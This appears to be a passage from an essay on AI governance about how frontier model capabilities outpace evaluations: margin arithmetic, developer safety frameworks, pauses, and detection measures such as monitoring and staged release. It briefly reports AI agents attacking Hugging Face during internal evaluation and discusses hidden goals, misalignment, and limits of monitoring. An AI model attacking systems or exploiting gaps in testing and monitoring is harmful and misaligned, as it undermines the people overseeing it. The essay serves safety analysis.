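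Tests can also become too easy to set an upper limit on a model's abilities, and a developer then can't measure the margin it meant to leave. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments. Its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

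### Thirteen months of margin

Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with an upper bound of 13 months. Suppose a developer tests every six months and its latest model is exactly on trend. By the next test, the trend will have advanced six months, and a new model could be another seven months ahead. The safety margin therefore has to cover 13 months of progress, or 19 months using the upper bound.

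| Situation | Margin if a model can be 7 months ahead | Margin if a model can be 13 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | 10 months | 16 months |
| Tests every six months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Tests every six months, with progress at twice the old rate | 19 months | 25 months |
| Tests every six months, with a missed fivefold gain from elicitation | 22 months | 28 months |

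All figures are in months of progress at the old rate. The third row assumes that a model's lead over the trend stays the same size when progress speeds up. The last row is cautious because developers constantly improve their prompts and tools, and the trend already includes some of those gains.

The example also assumes that the last test measured the model fully and that stronger safeguards are ready the day they are needed. If those safeguards take four months to build, the margin needs to be four months larger. If the latest model was three months behind the trend, the next one could be 16 months ahead of that model instead of 13. The seven-month lead comes from one model in one field, so a larger lead is possible.

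A developer can avoid most of the six months by testing every new model before anyone uses it. Testing doesn't prevent the overshoot, since a finished model may already have crossed the threshold before its safeguards are ready. But the developer can then hold the model back, and the result is a commercial delay rather than a safety failure. This works only if the developer delays all use, including by its own staff, until the safeguards are ready.

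### What developers and regulators require

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required the company to test its models every three months or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and to keep a sixfold buffer below each threshold. At ninefold growth a year, that buffer covers about ten months, almost exactly the margin in the table for tests every three months and a model seven months ahead.

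Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluations is "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large a buffer should be. The company had also found that one set of tests wasn't designed to establish the buffer. In the same update, it dropped a rule about spending 1 per cent of compute on elicitation. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to test well.

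The longer interval may have been a sensible trade, even if it looks like a retreat. It adds three months to the margin, whereas overlooking one good elicitation technique could add nine. Dropping the numerical buffer is harder to defend, because even a rough figure, revised as evidence came in, would have shown outsiders how much surprise the company was prepared for.

Anthropic's latest published version, from July 2026, relies on argument instead. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, does use forecasts. Anthropic counts it as crossed if the company observes or expects a doubling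 in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. Because an expected doubling counts, a company that uses this rule properly can act before the doubling happens.

Anthropic's reports show how an unusually large jump in capability weakens a safety argument. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company argued partly that because earlier models had shown no sign of coherent hidden goals, a broadly similar model probably had none. It gave this argument less weight than before because the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between previous releases. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged them minor for this model but said the same standard of work wouldn't be good enough for much more capable ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities "might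 change suddenly with scale".

When OpenAI (2023) introduced its first framework, it promised to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks, and it included a process for finding categories of risk that nobody yet knew about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three tracked categories, including biological and chemical abilities. According to The Decoder, an ability has to meet five criteria to count as relevant, one of which is that it can be measured. OpenAI handles less understood dangers separately, as research categories for which it develops new tests. That is a reasonable way to divide effort, but an unnoticed ability can't meet the measurability criterion, so it gets attention only if OpenAI finds it through that research.

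The framework is better on elicitation. It calls for testers to approximate the full ability an attacker could extract, using the best tools available. It also covers updates to a released model that prove unexpectedly capable.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how to act on a lower bound. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release because it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability. By 1 September, after more tests, the company had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met that threshold and needed stronger safeguards. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have slowed the release weeks later.

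Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the arithmetic above. Its first version, in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of finetuning progress. The 2025 versions use early-warning tests, each with an alert level set to trigger before a model could reach the dangerous level undetected. The company also tries to test models with the tools people are likely to add. But the alert level depends on a forecast, and it is safe only if its designers allowed for models well ahead of the trend.

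The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) addresses the problem more directly than any other rule. Signatories estimate when they expect to have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built, and explain their assumptions. They agree to keep a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that understate the model's ability, to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and to monitor models after release. The code lets developers set the size of the margin, so a signatory could choose a margin of one month or 19 months.

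These duties overlap with what the companies already do. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices align with the European code and California's frontier AI law. The document keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a margin measured in months.

### Slow down, trust the trend or prepare to respond

Some people conclude that companies should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), now Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing risk needs time to catch up. He cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and worries that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. If people can't list the abilities a new model will have, the argument goes, the one thing they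 can control is how quickly new models arrive. Releasing models half as often would give people twice as long to notice what the existing ones can do.

Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It will also try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train others.

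Six weeks is a short time for noticing abilities, though it is a long time in a commercial race. People took seven weeks to discover step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 and nearly three months to discover Sydney's hostility. Delaying the next training run gives people more time with the current model, whereas delaying release leaves fewer people to discover what the model can do.

Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the question was "what would you do with the extra time?" and that year's models were too weak to teach much about alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legal speed limits. The practical objection is competition, which Anthropic gave in February as its reason for no longer promising to meet its full safety standards regardless of what rivals do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,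 GovAI, an AI governance research centre, agrees that honesty about such limits is better than a promise the company won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI now also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, points out that the company refers to perplexity as a way of measuring progress, and dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate their safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. But perplexity would be a poor limit on its own, because it misses most of what reasoning models gained after pretraining.

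The case for planning by trends is that surprises have usually been small compared with the time available. Mythos Preview's lead was measured in months. A company that extends the trend line and adds a margin of a year or so will be right most of the time and can spend its effort on dangers it knows about. Most of Zhang and colleagues' curves still held for models released a few months later, which gives this approach some support.

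The main exception is mathematics, which is awkward because it is probably the closest of the six subjects to hacking. Trend lines are a good way to decide how much margin to leave for overshoots, but they give no information about an ability that has no test.

 

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues that governments should prepare to respond to new abilities by agreeing on basic safeguards now, learning from incidents and strengthening the rules as abilities change. This approach doesn't depend on predicting the next ability. In cybersecurity, OpenAI describes a brief "defender's window" in which defenders can use advanced AI to repair software before attackers have the same tools. Backups, quick repairs and good records help against attacks that nobody predicted.

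Responding to incidents works badly when the first one is very large or can't be undone, as with an engineered disease. A critic of OpenAI's framework argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that developers need to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. The International AI Safety Report calls the underlying difficulty an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Preparing to respond deserves much of the effort for hacking, where most damage is repairable and defenders can use the same models, but it is a poor substitute for a wide safety margin when the risk is biological weapons.

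### Which measures catch which surprises

| Measure | Accidental discovery | Late-noticed ability | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exploratory testing | Sometimes, if testers can follow up odd results | The best chance before release | Only if testers can compare the result with a forecast |
| Staged release | Rarely | Yes, if the early users are numerous and varied | Limits the harm while safeguards catch up |
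| Monitoring | Yes, if it covers the company's own experiments | Yes, once somebody uses the ability | Shows how people use the stronger model |
| Incident reporting | Spreads the finding between companies | Only after something goes wrong | Warns companies whose models are a few months behind |

Exploratory testing means giving people time to play with a model without a fixed list of questions. Researchers found emergent misalignment in much this way. Outsiders may be better at it than staff, because staff know what the model is supposed to do. In November, OpenAI began its first embedded assessments with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have employee-like access at Anthropic. Such access will help most with finding unnoticed abilities if the assessors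 use some of it to explore questions nobody assigned.

Staged release involves an unavoidable trade-off between limiting access to a model and discovering what it can do. Suppose one user in 100,000 would stumble on a particular ability in a month. A trial with 1,000 users has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in that time, and one with 50,000 users has a 39 per cent chance. With a million users, somebody is almost certain to find it, but by then a million people have the model. A small trial is therefore a good way to contain a known danger but a poor way to find an unknown one, unless the developer picks unusually inventive users.

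The first stage also has to begin before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets out safeguards for three stages: isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

Monitoring can work without a list of abilities if it looks for results, such as a model gaining access it shouldn't have. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. Such monitoring wouldn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't see how people use it.

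Reports have to reach someone who can act on them, and the early complaint about Sydney never did. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI calls for common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents, which would help with failures like that one. But incident rules cover harm, and most abilities that are noticed late are harmless when someone first finds them. The players who first got GPT-3 to reason in steps had no incident to report. A developer that wanted to hear about discoveries like theirs would also need a channel for reporting surprising successes and someone whose job was to read those reports.
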